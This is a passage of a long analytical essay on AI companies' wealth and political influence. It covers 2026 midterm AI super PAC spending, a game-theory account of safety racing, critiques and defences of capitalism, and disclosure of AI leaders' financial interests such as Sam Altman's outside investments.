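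Almost all of middle-income citizens' apparent influence on policy disappears once the analysis accounts for what affluent citizens want. Proposals passed about 18% of the time when one in five affluent people supported them, and about 45% of the time when four in five did. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens get what they want mainly when richer people want it too.

Critics reanalyzed the same data. In *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015), Omar Bashir argued that the original method badly underestimates the influence of the middle class. The preferences of the middle class and the affluent have a correlation of 0.78, so a regression cannot easily separate their effects. The full model also explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien counted how often each group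 got its way. Majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%.

Gilens replied to another critic, Peter Enns, that representation by coincidence isn't enough, because it fails whenever interests diverge. That is a fair point about democracy, but it doesn't answer the objections to the estimate of almost zero influence. Counting wins is also flawed, because it treats a narrow disagreement about a minor issue the same as a sharp one about taxes.

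The study is also less relevant to AI fortunes than people often assume. An income of $146,000 is closer to a schoolteacher's than to Musk's, and surveys reach too few billionaires to measure their views. The data end eight years before super PACs existed. The finding about interest groups is more relevant because AI companies are an interest group. Critics have also challenged that finding less.

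### AI money in the 2026 elections

Two rival networks did most of the AI-related political spending in the midterms. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, draw on tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors, and try to make the industry's money a political liability for anyone who accepts it.

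| Group | Position | Results in November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | Light regulation, one national law | Lost close races in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina; won one in Florida and many safe seats |
| Public First | Binding rules for leading AI companies | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Against the industry's political power | Every candidate they opposed lost |

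Groups that favour regulation spent $44.4 million, according to Gage, more than the $27.9 million spent by Leading the Future and its allies. Her combined figure of $72.3 million is slightly lower than Sataua's because it comes from a different tracker. According to Campaign Legal Center, AI companies and their leaders gave more than $180 million. That is far more than the groups spent, presumably because much of the money went to nonprofits or remained unspent.

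The most expensive race was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's main AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. By Sledge's count, the race accounted for more than 40% of the two networks' primary spending. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another supporter of regulation. Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety.

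After that, the networks became cautious. By late October, only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most they spent on one of these races was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

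The win rates are weak evidence of the money's effect, because the Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in a wave election. Of the 13 candidates Gage names as backed by the two networks, all five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost. A candidate's party predicted the result far better than the source of the money did. The wave also explains the smaller groups' perfect record, since nearly all their targets were Republicans.

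A super PAC that spends money on safe seats raises its win rate without changing who wins. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, argues that super PACs back near-certain winners both to improve that rate and to buy or reward loyalty. If the money does buy loyalty, Leading the Future's influence depends less on its three defeats than on how the politicians it supported in safe seats vote over the next two years.

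The money itself also became an issue. Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the big technology companies, found 136 federal and governors' races with advertisements about holding the industry to account, compared with two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024 (*The AI Election*, 2026). One advertisement attacked a North Carolina Republican for having an AI super PAC's support. But Hashim, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), thinks AI decided few votes outside some local contests. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but Hiscott and Hendrycks note in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (2026) that more people named corruption and the cost of living.

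### Votes, force and divided billionaires

The local votes on data centres are better evidence that people can defeat a rich industry. On 3 November opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 ballot measures in ten states, losing only in Harwood, North Dakota. Voters in Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into the city's charter, and voters in Perry, Ohio, placed conditions on companies that want tax breaks, according to a Semafor report quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026). Goldman Sachs warned investors that moratoriums could affect about 45% of the planned expansion of American data centres.

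These voters' power came from control over land, and they would still have it if AI took every job. That counts against Amodei's assumption that citizens without economic leverage have no influence. But this power is narrow. A town can refuse a building, but it cannot decide what a company trains or who owns the result, and the company can build somewhere else. Musk responded to the results by saying that data centres in space were looking attractive. Unlike most decisions about AI, these measures went directly to voters, so the industry had no elected representative to lobby afterwards.

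Governments also have police and armies, which billionaires lack. Russia arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then its richest man, in 2003, and China stopped the stock market listing of Jack Ma's company Ant Group in 2020. These cases show that a state can overpower a very rich person, but they offer little reassurance to supporters of democracy, because neither government answered to voters. States have also depended on people who can refuse orders to use force. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed partly because troops would not attack the parliament building in Moscow. A government with automated weapons would not face such refusals, but the companies that supplied the weapons might gain power over it.

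The rich also disagree with one another. In 2024 Musk supported a California bill on AI safety, SB 1047, that OpenAI opposed, and in 2026 Anthropic and Brockman funded opposing sides. Such rivalry can stop any one faction from taking over, but it protects the public less where the wealthy agree, and it doesn't give people without money a faction of their own. In New York's 12th district, voters could choose a candidate whom neither AI network had backed, but outside groups spent more than $40 million competing for their attention.

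## What critics mean by excessive capitalism, and what its defenders answer

Critics of the AI industry's wealth and political influence often blame excessive capitalism, by which they mean private ownership and profit-seeking without the limits they think necessary. They disagree about which limits are missing. Some object that competition makes companies take risks at other people's expense, and want rules that make companies bear the cost. Others think the fortunes come from monopoly and want more competition. Egalitarians object to the size of the gaps in wealth, however people got rich, and want redistribution. Marxists think owners have taken something that society as a whole produced, and want common ownership.

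### Risks that fall on other people

In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, an essay for the socialist magazine Jacobin, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) argues that companies will go on "externalizing risks the rest of us never agreed to bear". One of his examples is that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google declared a "code red" and rushed out its own chatbot, Bard, even though employees had called it "a pathological liar" in internal discussions. The episode is good evidence that Google acted hastily, but since Bard did little harm except to Google's reputation, it is weak evidence that a company would accept a grave danger.

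In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) starts from Elon Musk's story about an AI whose only task is to pick strawberries, and which ends civilisation by covering the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang suspects that technologists find this plausible because their own companies behave the same way, growing as fast as they can without asking whether the goal makes sense. The people in charge could ask, but capitalism doesn't reward them for it. Chiang wants regulation, and he wants companies to rethink how they practise capitalism without abandoning it.

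Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) that the comparison is good but has little to do with capitalism in particular. He argued that evolution selects for reproduction just as relentlessly, and politics selects for winning votes.

A simple game shows how competition can produce this result even when nobody is reckless. Suppose two companies compete for $10 billion in profit, and each chooses to test its model carefully or to race. If they make the same choice, they split the profit equally. If only one races, it gets $9 billion and the careful company gets $1 billion. Each company that races adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, which would cost each company's owners $10 billion and everyone else $1 trillion.

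If A races alone, it can expect 9 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, and B can expect 1 − 1 = 0. If both race, the risk is 20% and each can expect 5 − 2 = 3. The table gives A's result first, in billions of dollars.

| | B is careful | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is careful | 5, 5 | 0, 8 |
| A races | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

Whatever B does, A is $3 billion better off racing, and the same is true for B. So both race and get $3 billion each, although they would have gotten $5 billion each if both had been careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone else faces an expected loss of $200 billion, which doesn't appear in the table because neither company pays it.

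Racing always wins a company $4 billion of profit from its rival. A 10% chance of losing $40 billion is an expected loss of $4 billion, so both companies will race if each would lose less than $40 billion in a catastrophe. They do so even though any risk of catastrophe leaves them worse off than if both had been careful.

The game changes if the owners have more to lose and most of the danger comes from the first company to race. Suppose a catastrophe would cost each company's owners $50 billion, and a second company joining the race raises the risk only from 10% to 11%.

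| | B is careful | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is careful | 5, 5 | −4, 4 |
| A races | 4, −4 | −0.5, −0.5 |

Here neither company wants to race if the other is careful, because 5 is better than 4. But a company that expects its rival to race will race too, because losing 0.5 is better than losing 4. Mistrust alone can start this race, and inspections that let each company see what the other is doing could stop it. Inspections wouldn't be enough in the prisoner's dilemma, where each company gains by racing even if it knows its rival is careful.

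Companies that face the prisoner's dilemma year after year may still cooperate if each threatens to race forever once the other does. With the numbers in the first table, the threat works if next year's profit is worth at least 60% as much to them as this year's. Most industries easily meet this condition, but the threat fails if a one-year lead in AI lets the winner keep the market for good. Antitrust law is another obstacle, because competitors who agree to delay their products can look like a cartel.

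### Fortunes as rent

Economic rent is income above what was needed to get someone to supply their work or capital. If an engineer would have taken a job for $1 million and gets $3 million, $2 million is rent. Greg Brockman wondered in 2017 what would take him to $1 billion, and his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion by 2026. If the hope of $1 billion would have been enough to keep him at work, the other nearly $29 billion is rent.

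Monopoly is the usual source of large rents, because a company without competitors can charge more than its costs require. Chiang worries more about monopoly than about superintelligence. He argues that Google, Facebook and Amazon dominated their markets but escaped antitrust scrutiny because they didn't raise prices for consumers. He observes that it was almost impossible to run a business online without using Google.

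In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson extend the complaint from prices to the kind of technology companies develop. Companies can develop machines that replace workers or machines that give workers new tasks, and Acemoglu and Johnson think a small group of technology leaders is making that choice for everyone. City Journal quotes a passage in which they say the leaders' vision "amplifies the wealth and power of this narrow elite". In *Why the Power of Technology Rarely Goes to the People*, Acemoglu told Viswanath that throughout history, deliberate decisions have affected who gained from new technologies. Johnson told MIT News, in summary, that machines should be useful to people, not displace them.

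Britain's early factories are one of the critics' main examples. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%. Acemoglu and Johnson think wages caught up later because industry created new tasks and workers gained bargaining power. Other historians give more weight to rapid population growth and the long wars with France, so the example doesn't prove that bargaining power was decisive. But it does show that the gains can take longer than a working life to spread.

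The monopoly critique is hard to apply to AI companies today, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic makes an operating profit. Their founders' fortunes are based on rents that investors expect in the future. Investors would not have valued Anthropic at $1.3 trillion if they had expected competition to hold profits to the ordinary return on capital.

Breaking up a monopoly could also make the danger worse. If the two companies in the first table merged, the new company would get the whole $10 billion by being careful and would have no rival to take customers from, so racing would only add risk. Splitting it in two would bring back the prisoner's dilemma. A real monopolist might still hurry to get its revenue sooner, and it would ignore most of the harm to outsiders. But critics who want both more competition and less racing need safety rules as well as antitrust cases.

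### Gaps that are unjust however they arose

An egalitarian would object to extreme fortunes even in a safe and competitive industry. The philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that nobody deserves the talents or family they were born with, and that inequalities in wealth are just only if they benefit the worst-off. A founder's $20 billion would pass this test only if cutting it to, say, $2 billion would leave the poorest people worse off.

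Luck has played a large part in AI fortunes. By Andrew Benson's estimates, scaled to the offering price, an Anthropic employee hired in 2024 holds 15 to 20 times as much stock as one hired in 2026. Early employees took more risk, but few people would say they worked or contributed 15 times as much. Limitarians, who think nobody should hold more than a certain amount of wealth, would object to the founders' stakes even if luck had played no part.

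The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued against egalitarians in 1987 that it matters morally whether everyone has enough, not whether some have more. On his view, if AI made everyone comfortable, a trillionaire's wealth would be no cause for complaint.

The lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick, in *Extinction-level capitalism*, gives a reason to doubt this. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI will raise living standards, and expects AI companies to provide many of the benefits directly, much as employers did in nineteenth-century company towns. The American constitution protects free speech, so the government can't stop someone's unemployment cheque for criticising it. A private company has no such duty and could cut off its critics. People would have enough only as long as they stayed on good terms with the companies providing for them.

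Butterick stresses that none of this requires AI to malfunction or anyone to behave badly. He cites the political theorist Langdon Winner's study of a tomato-picking machine that University of California researchers developed in the 1950s. The machine worked well, but only large growers could afford it. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and about 32,000 jobs disappeared. The inventors worked for a public university, which complicates any argument that blames private ownership alone.

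### Who owns what everyone knows

The Marxist critique concerns what the owners have taken. Karl Marx called machinery dead labour because it embodies the work of the people who made it and needs living workers to set it in motion. In 1858 he wrote, in notes quoted in *On the origins of Marx’s general intellect*, that machinery shows how far "general social knowledge has become a direct force of production". A language model fits this description better than any machine Marx knew. Its developers train it on what millions of people have written, and the company owns the result. Butterick found his own work in the training data of such models in 2022 and later brought some of the first lawsuits over the practice.

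Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff make the fullest version of the argument in *Inhuman Power* (2019). They think AI may become what Marx called a general condition of production, something every business needs, as factories once needed railways and electricity. A few companies would own it and charge everyone else to use it. Dyer-Witheford told Justie, in *The Rise of AI-Capitalism*, that the process will resemble landowners driving peasants off the land and into factories, but in reverse, with capital pushing out, over a long period, the workers it once gathered. He thinks the main problem may be powerlessness more than unemployment, because many people would still have jobs but employers would hardly need them.

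Their argument also revises Marx, who assumed that machines would always need people. Khreiche (2020), in *Book Review*, quotes their warning that AI with human-level abilities could make humanity "outdated hardware". They therefore reject the hope, common on the left, that workers could simply take over the machines and live on a basic income. Dyer-Witheford says in DigiLabour's *Dyer-Witheford* that this would leave people at the mercy of companies that had become almost godlike. He favours sharing wealth across the world, slower growth and democratic control of research.

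Critics of this view can reply that knowledge, unlike land, isn't used up when someone takes it. When Anthropic trains on a public web page, the page stays available, and any rival can train on it too. Rivals lack the chips and engineers that Anthropic paid for. This reply works better for an encyclopedia article than for a novel whose readers can now get an imitation for free.

Dividing Anthropic's $1.3 trillion equally among everyone alive would give each person about $160, once, which suggests that money isn't the main issue. Common ownership would matter much more for who decides what the company builds, but Marxist critics say less about how eight billion owners would make that decision.

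### What the defenders say

Large rewards get difficult things done. Suppose a founder gives up $2 million in salary to start a company with a 1% chance of success. The founder breaks even on average only if success brings $200 million, and a cautious person would want more. Critics think the winners get far more than was necessary, but the winners made their choice when failure was likely, and for each of them about 99 other founders got nothing. By this reasoning, Brockman's $29 billion might not all be rent, because the hope of a very large prize may have made a small chance of success worth taking.

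This explains some of the rewards in AI but probably not all of them. Each of Anthropic's founders holds about 100 times the $200 million in the example, and they left well-paid jobs in an industry that would gladly have rehired them. The incentive argument is also harder to make for a dangerous technology, because if the hope of a fortune makes people build AI sooner, only those who want AI soon will count that as a benefit, and those who think it is arriving too fast will object to it.

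Robert Nozick defended large fortunes without appealing to their effects. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asks readers to imagine a society with whatever distribution of wealth they think just. The basketball star Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from each ticket to his home games. A million people attend that season, and he ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else. Everyone was entitled to their money and chose to spend it this way, so Nozick sees no injustice in the result. A government that wanted to restore the original distribution would have to keep stopping people from spending as they liked, or keep taking the money back afterwards.

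Much of the AI industry's income is paid voluntarily, as those 25 cents were. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT because they want to, and Anthropic's customers chose to pay it $16.3 billion in half a year. Anyone who calls the founders' fortunes unjust has to say which of these transactions was wrong, or explain how fair transactions can add up to an unfair result.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen took up the second task in 1977. He argued that the fans had agreed only to watch basketball, not to the power that Chamberlain's wealth might give him over other people, including children not yet born. This is a reasonable worry about people who can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on elections, though it sounds far-fetched for Chamberlain's $250,000.

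Nozick's own principles also limit how far AI companies can rely on him. He defends only property that people first acquired fairly, and Butterick's lawsuits are about whether the companies acquired their training data fairly. He also treats actions that put other people at risk as a separate problem, which may call for compensation or a ban. Even if his example justifies the fortune, it doesn't justify the risk of catastrophe, because an AI company's customers consent only to a subscription and nobody has consented to that risk on behalf of humanity.

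In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek argues that knowledge of what people need and can do is scattered among millions of them, and that no planner could collect it all. Prices convey much of this information. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without needing to know why. Similarly, a hospital and a video game studio can each decide whether an AI model is worth its price, without a ministry ranking their needs. Some left-wing writers hope that AI itself could collect enough information to plan an economy. Hayek would probably have answered that people often discover what they want only when they have to choose and pay.

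Prices reflect only the costs that somebody has to pay. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek accepted that the price system fails when a factory's smoke harms its neighbours, and that governments then need another method. The risk of an AI catastrophe is the same problem on a much larger scale, so his argument supports letting the market decide how AI is used more than it supports relying on the market for safety.

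Defenders also emphasise how much of the value goes to users. William Nordhaus estimated that the average innovator keeps only 2% of the value they create. If AI companies did the same, Anthropic's $1.3 trillion would imply about $64 trillion in benefits for other people. Investors probably hope for a larger share, but even if the company kept a fifth, others would get four times as much as its shareholders. A critic can reply that the workers who lose their jobs may not be among the users who gain.

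Defenders finally argue that government control, the realistic alternative to private ownership, may be worse. Lovely reports that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, remarked that it was really weird for AI not to be a government project. But a government that ran AI would add the most powerful technology to the police, courts and army it already has. Today a researcher who distrusts one laboratory can move to another, a customer can switch, and rival companies have reason to point out each other's failures. With a single state laboratory, people would lose all of these checks.

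Butterick criticizes the AI companies, but he has a similar fear about public wealth. Venezuela was a stable democracy from 1958 until the 1990s. After his election in 1998, Hugo Chávez put loyalists in charge of the state oil company, spent its revenue on popular social programmes, and used the support he gained to take control of the courts and end term limits. The Gulf monarchies give their citizens housing and healthcare but no vote. Butterick admits that Norway has remained a strong democracy, and historical studies disagree about whether oil generally harms democracy. Still, Venezuela shows that public ownership can make it easier for one leader to take over.

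### The same technology under other systems

The University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* quotes Chiang's view that most fears about technology are really fears about how capitalism will use it. If he is right, changing the economic system should reduce the dangers of AI even if the technology stays the same.

The Soviet Union had no shareholders, but it ran some of the most dangerous projects in history. It signed the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992. At Chernobyl, specialists had known since 1983 that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power, but nobody had properly warned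 the operators who pressed the shutdown button in 1986. The managers had production targets and careers at stake rather than fortunes, and the state that owned the plants also controlled the inspectors and the newspapers.

The Soviet Union was a dictatorship as well as a planned economy, so its record can't show which of the two was to blame. In France, a company that the state has owned for most of its history runs the nuclear plants, which have produced most of the country's electricity for decades without a disaster like Chernobyl. France has also had a free press and competitive elections. State ownership seems compatible with safety when outsiders can find out about problems and punish those responsible.

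States can also be in the same position as the two companies, competing for military advantage instead of profit. The United States had about 31,000 nuclear warheads at its peak in the 1960s and the Soviet Union about 40,000 in the 1980s, although both governments said they would have preferred a world with fewer. In 1987 they agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and to let each other's inspectors check, and neither had to change its economic system first.

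China offers an imperfect test with AI itself. Its leading AI companies are mostly private. DeepSeek belongs to the founder of a hedge fund, and Alibaba's shares trade on stock exchanges. But the state directs much of the investment and can overrule any owner. In 2017 the government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, which suggests that the pressure for speed doesn't come only from investors.

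Private money still makes a large difference to the scale of the effort. Private AI investment in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 23 times China's, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*. That puts China's at about $12 billion, although the comparison leaves out state funding. An official who ordered that much spending on chips would get none of the profit, so a market with huge potential rewards unsurprisingly spends more.

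Yet the best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones. Lovely cites a 2023 article by Helen Toner and two colleagues, in which Chinese researchers put the gap at two to three years or more. Toner and her colleagues also thought that an American slowdown would slow China, whose developers relied heavily on research published abroad. If so, American capitalism may determine how fast both countries advance. That is less certain now that the gap is smaller, because China may be able to continue on its own.

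Worker cooperatives would keep the market but give each company to its staff. If Anthropic's founders and employees had divided their $433 billion equally on the first day of trading, about 5,300 people would have had $82 million each. That would be much fairer within the company, and no founder would have a special vote. But the cooperative would still compete with its rivals, and the figures in the first table would stay the same. Every member would have a reason to race, and the danger would still fall mostly on outsiders. OpenAI's staff used their collective power to bring back Sam Altman in 2023, so workers' control doesn't guarantee caution. A rich cooperative also has a reason to stay small, since each new member reduces everyone else's share.

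The remaining system is a capitalist market with strict liability, under which a company must pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. In the first game, damages of more than $30 billion would make racing unprofitable, because those damages and the owners' own $10 billion loss would together raise the expected cost above the $4 billion gain. The catastrophe costs other people $1 trillion, so a court would have grounds to award far more.

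The company couldn't pay the damages. If a court can take only the $9 billion the racer earned, the expected cost of racing is 10% of $19 billion, or $1.9 billion, and racing is still worthwhile. Nobody could collect damages after human extinction.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed getting round this by charging heavy damages for smaller accidents that show a company was risking a much larger one. If racing had a 75% chance of causing one of these smaller accidents, damages of slightly more than $4 billion would be enough to stop the race, and either company could afford them. The method works only if smaller accidents happen first and courts recognise them as warnings. Compulsory insurance could also help, because an insurer would want to inspect a company before covering it.

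### Capitalism, weak rules and concentrated control

On this evidence, the race is mainly a problem of weak rules. Private companies and states both race when others bear the risk, and both can stop if someone can inspect them and penalise cheating. Lovely ends his essay by calling the conflict "capitalism versus humanity", which fits the commercial race better than the arms race. Capitalism is partly responsible for the speed, because no other system has put so much money into AI so quickly, and each billion invested adds to the number of people who would lose money if the work slowed down.

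Monopoly rent is also a problem of weak rules. Many supporters of capitalism dislike it as much as critics do, because it rewards owners for blocking competitors. A government can reduce it through antitrust cases or taxes without ending private ownership, as long as it also deals with the race that more competition could cause.

The inequality is more closely tied to capitalism itself. When people can own a company and keep what it earns, a successful AI company will make its owners rich even in a safe and competitive market. Taxes can shrink the gap afterwards, as they do in many capitalist countries, but safety and antitrust rules would not close it. A socialist state could prevent private fortunes. Soviet officials had special shops and country houses instead, a much smaller advantage in wealth, but they had far more power over other people.

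The fear of dependence applies to any system in which a few people control AI that does most of the work. Citizens who live on benefits from a company can lose them by offending it. The same is true of citizens who live on benefits from an unaccountable state, which also controls the police. The workers Dyer-Witheford describes would be as unnecessary to a ministry as to a corporation. Changing who owns the AI would help them only if they could also remove the people in charge.

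## Disclosing the financial interests of those who control AI

To hold the leaders of an AI company to account, directors, regulators and voters need to know what those leaders stand to gain. Leaders could disclose their pay, their stakes in the company, their investments in other businesses, their promises to charity, and any agreements about how they will vote their shares. They could disclose these to the board only, to a regulator in confidence, or to the public. A disclosure made when the company lists on a stock market comes too late to influence the decision to release a model three years earlier.

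### What a listing makes public

US law requires little of this until a company sells shares to the public.

| | Private company | Listed company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stakes | Usually nothing | Holdings of directors, top executives and anyone with more than 5% of a class of voting shares |
| Pay | Usually nothing | Pay of the chief executive, the finance chief and the three other best-paid executives |
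| Outside investments | Usually nothing | Some of those that do business with the company |
| Pledges to charity | Whatever the donor announces | Whatever the donor announces |
| Voting agreements | Usually nothing | Those that affect control of the company |

A listed company must also report its related-party transactions. These are deals worth more than $120,000 in which a director, an executive, a holder of more than 5% of its shares or a close relative of any of them has a material interest. The company must name the person, describe the deal and state the dollar value of the person's interest. A prospectus for a first listing covers about three years of such deals.

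These rules exist to protect investors, who worry about different things from the rest of the public. A founder's multibillion-dollar stake in the company reassures shareholders because it makes the founder want the share price to rise, but people worried about a dangerous model see the same stake as a conflict of interest.

Greg Brockman helped run OpenAI for ten years before the public learned that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion, and he revealed it only because Musk's lawyer questioned him in court. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026) reports that in 2017 Altman gave Brockman a share of his family office, the firm that manages Altman's own investments, then worth $10 million. An adviser to Musk wrote at the time that Brockman would have "a greater allegiance to Sam" as a result. When asked in court whether he was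 loyal to Altman, Brockman said he didn't know that he would put it quite like that. He also owned shares in the chipmaker Cerebras at various times when OpenAI was discussing whether to buy the company.

Anthropic's founders likewise ran the company for more than five years before its prospectus disclosed their exact stakes, and even the prospectus left gaps. Benjamin Mann, there from the start, does not appear in its ownership table. He is apparently not one of the executives whose holdings the company must list, and he presumably owns less than 5%, the threshold for listing other shareholders. That threshold is high for such a valuable company. Even if none of Amazon's and Google's shares carry votes, 5% of the remaining stock was worth more than $40 billion on 4 December 2026, and someone could own nearly twice as much as Dario Amodei without appearing in the table.

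*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mann was among the AI insiders who signed a letter to the US government in July. Its readers had no way of knowing how much money he had at stake. Dina also reports that the seven founders who control the company's votes may name ranked successors in confidence, so the public knows who controls Anthropic today but not who would replace a founder.

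Neither California's SB 53 nor the European Union's AI Act requires the leaders of AI companies to disclose their shares, pay or outside investments. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Under the AI Act, developers must document their models and summarise their training data, and those with the most capable models must also assess the risks. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise to set incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, but they need not publish what their leaders own. The AI Act does require each scientist on the panel that advises its regulators to publish a declaration of interests.

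### Altman's outside investments

Altman has long said that he owns no shares in OpenAI, and his salary there was $66,000 in 2024, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026). In May 2026 he admitted in court to an indirect stake through the start-up investor Y Combinator, which he used to run. Tech Brew reports that Musk's lawyer accused Altman of misleading the Senate in 2023, and that Altman's lawyers complained of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations".

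His outside investments are worth far more than his salary. A document shown at the trial listed his holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) gives values for several of these holdings. The last column of the table shows whether OpenAI would have to report its deals with each company if it were publicly traded. Under the federal rules, a deal generally doesn't have to be reported if the insider's only interest in it is owning less than 10% of the other business.

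| Company | Altman's stake at the end of 2025 | Would OpenAI have to report the deal? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helion (fusion power) | about $1.65 billion, roughly a third of the company | Yes |
| Stripe (payments) | $633 million | Probably not |
| Retro Biosciences (anti-ageing drugs) | $258 million | Only if he owns at least 10% |
| Cerebras (chips) | $3.2 million | Probably not |
| Reddit (social media) | None; more than $600 million in March 2024 | Probably not |

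This exception makes sense for Cerebras. OpenAI has a $10 billion computing deal with the company, but even if the deal doubled Cerebras's value, Altman would gain only $3.2 million.

Altman's role in OpenAI's deal with Reddit is harder to excuse. He owned just under 9% of Reddit when it went public in March 2024, and he then took part in negotiating the deal, which let OpenAI use Reddit's data and was worth $200 million according to GeekWire. Reddit's shares rose by about 10% when the companies announced the deal that May, which would have added about $60 million to the value of his stake if he still held all of it. Altman testified that the board had asked him to take part because he knew the matter best, that other people were in the room, and that the board was to approve the final terms.

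Most of the money is in Helion, which is trying to build the world's first fusion power plant and has no revenue. Altman invested $375 million in the company in 2021 and sat on its board until March 2026. He testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. In 2024 OpenAI signed an agreement that would let it buy Helion's power in future.

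Altman says he recused himself from that agreement on both sides. In court, he said the recusal covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", which left him free to suggest the partnership. He also acknowledged that he spent a huge part of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power, and he had done so while chairing the board of an energy company.

In April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also proposed that the company invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, up from $5.4 billion. If the report is right, the deal would have raised the paper value of Altman's stake by nearly $9 billion, from $1.65 billion to about $10.5 billion.

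OpenAI turned the investment down but got rights to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, and Helion has used that deal to attract other investors, according to Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026). When Altman left Helion's board, he said he would keep his financial interest and stay out of the negotiations, as Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board* reports.

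Even if OpenAI had been publicly listed, it would probably never have had to disclose the $500 million proposal, because companies must report deals they have made or are currently proposing, but not ones they have rejected.

### The inquiries into Altman

The Journal's article prompted two inquiries by Republican officials. On 8 May, James Comer, chair of the House Oversight Committee (2026), wrote to Altman about nonprofit money that might be inflating the value of companies executives have invested in. He cited press reports that OpenAI's earlier board had known too little about Altman's investments to tell how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals. He also cited reports that some employees avoided an internal chat channel about Helion for fear that their messages might end up in court.

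Comer's letter requested a briefing and OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015, all by 22 May, but contained no findings. It also requested the records of an audit committee that the board created after Altman's dismissal and return in 2023. Wieder's *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* reports that OpenAI has never disclosed what that committee found.

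Four days later, ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to examine OpenAI's listing documents with special care. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* lists all ten states, as does Reuters. *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny* (Wegmann, Ramkumar and Jin, 2026) named only six, and The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* also counted six signers. The Journal had seen a copy of the letter before it went out, perhaps before the last four had signed.

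The attorneys general accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing". Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026) reports that they warned state pension funds would be "forced buyers" of OpenAI's shares, because the funds invest in indexes that OpenAI would soon join. They also complained that Altman's lack of direct equity gave him little reason to care about OpenAI's results. Critics usually complain that other AI founders own too much of their companies, so no single stake would satisfy everyone.

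OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, defended Altman in court, testifying that he had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his other companies. Taylor is well placed to know what Altman has told the board since November 2023, when Taylor joined it, but he can't vouch for the years before that. Helen Toner, who was on the earlier board, alleges that Altman never told it that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which he controlled until 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Taylor also has a possible conflict of interest, since he runs an AI company, Sierra, and has promised to stay out of discussions where its interests overlap with OpenAI's, according to an earlier Fortune article (2024).

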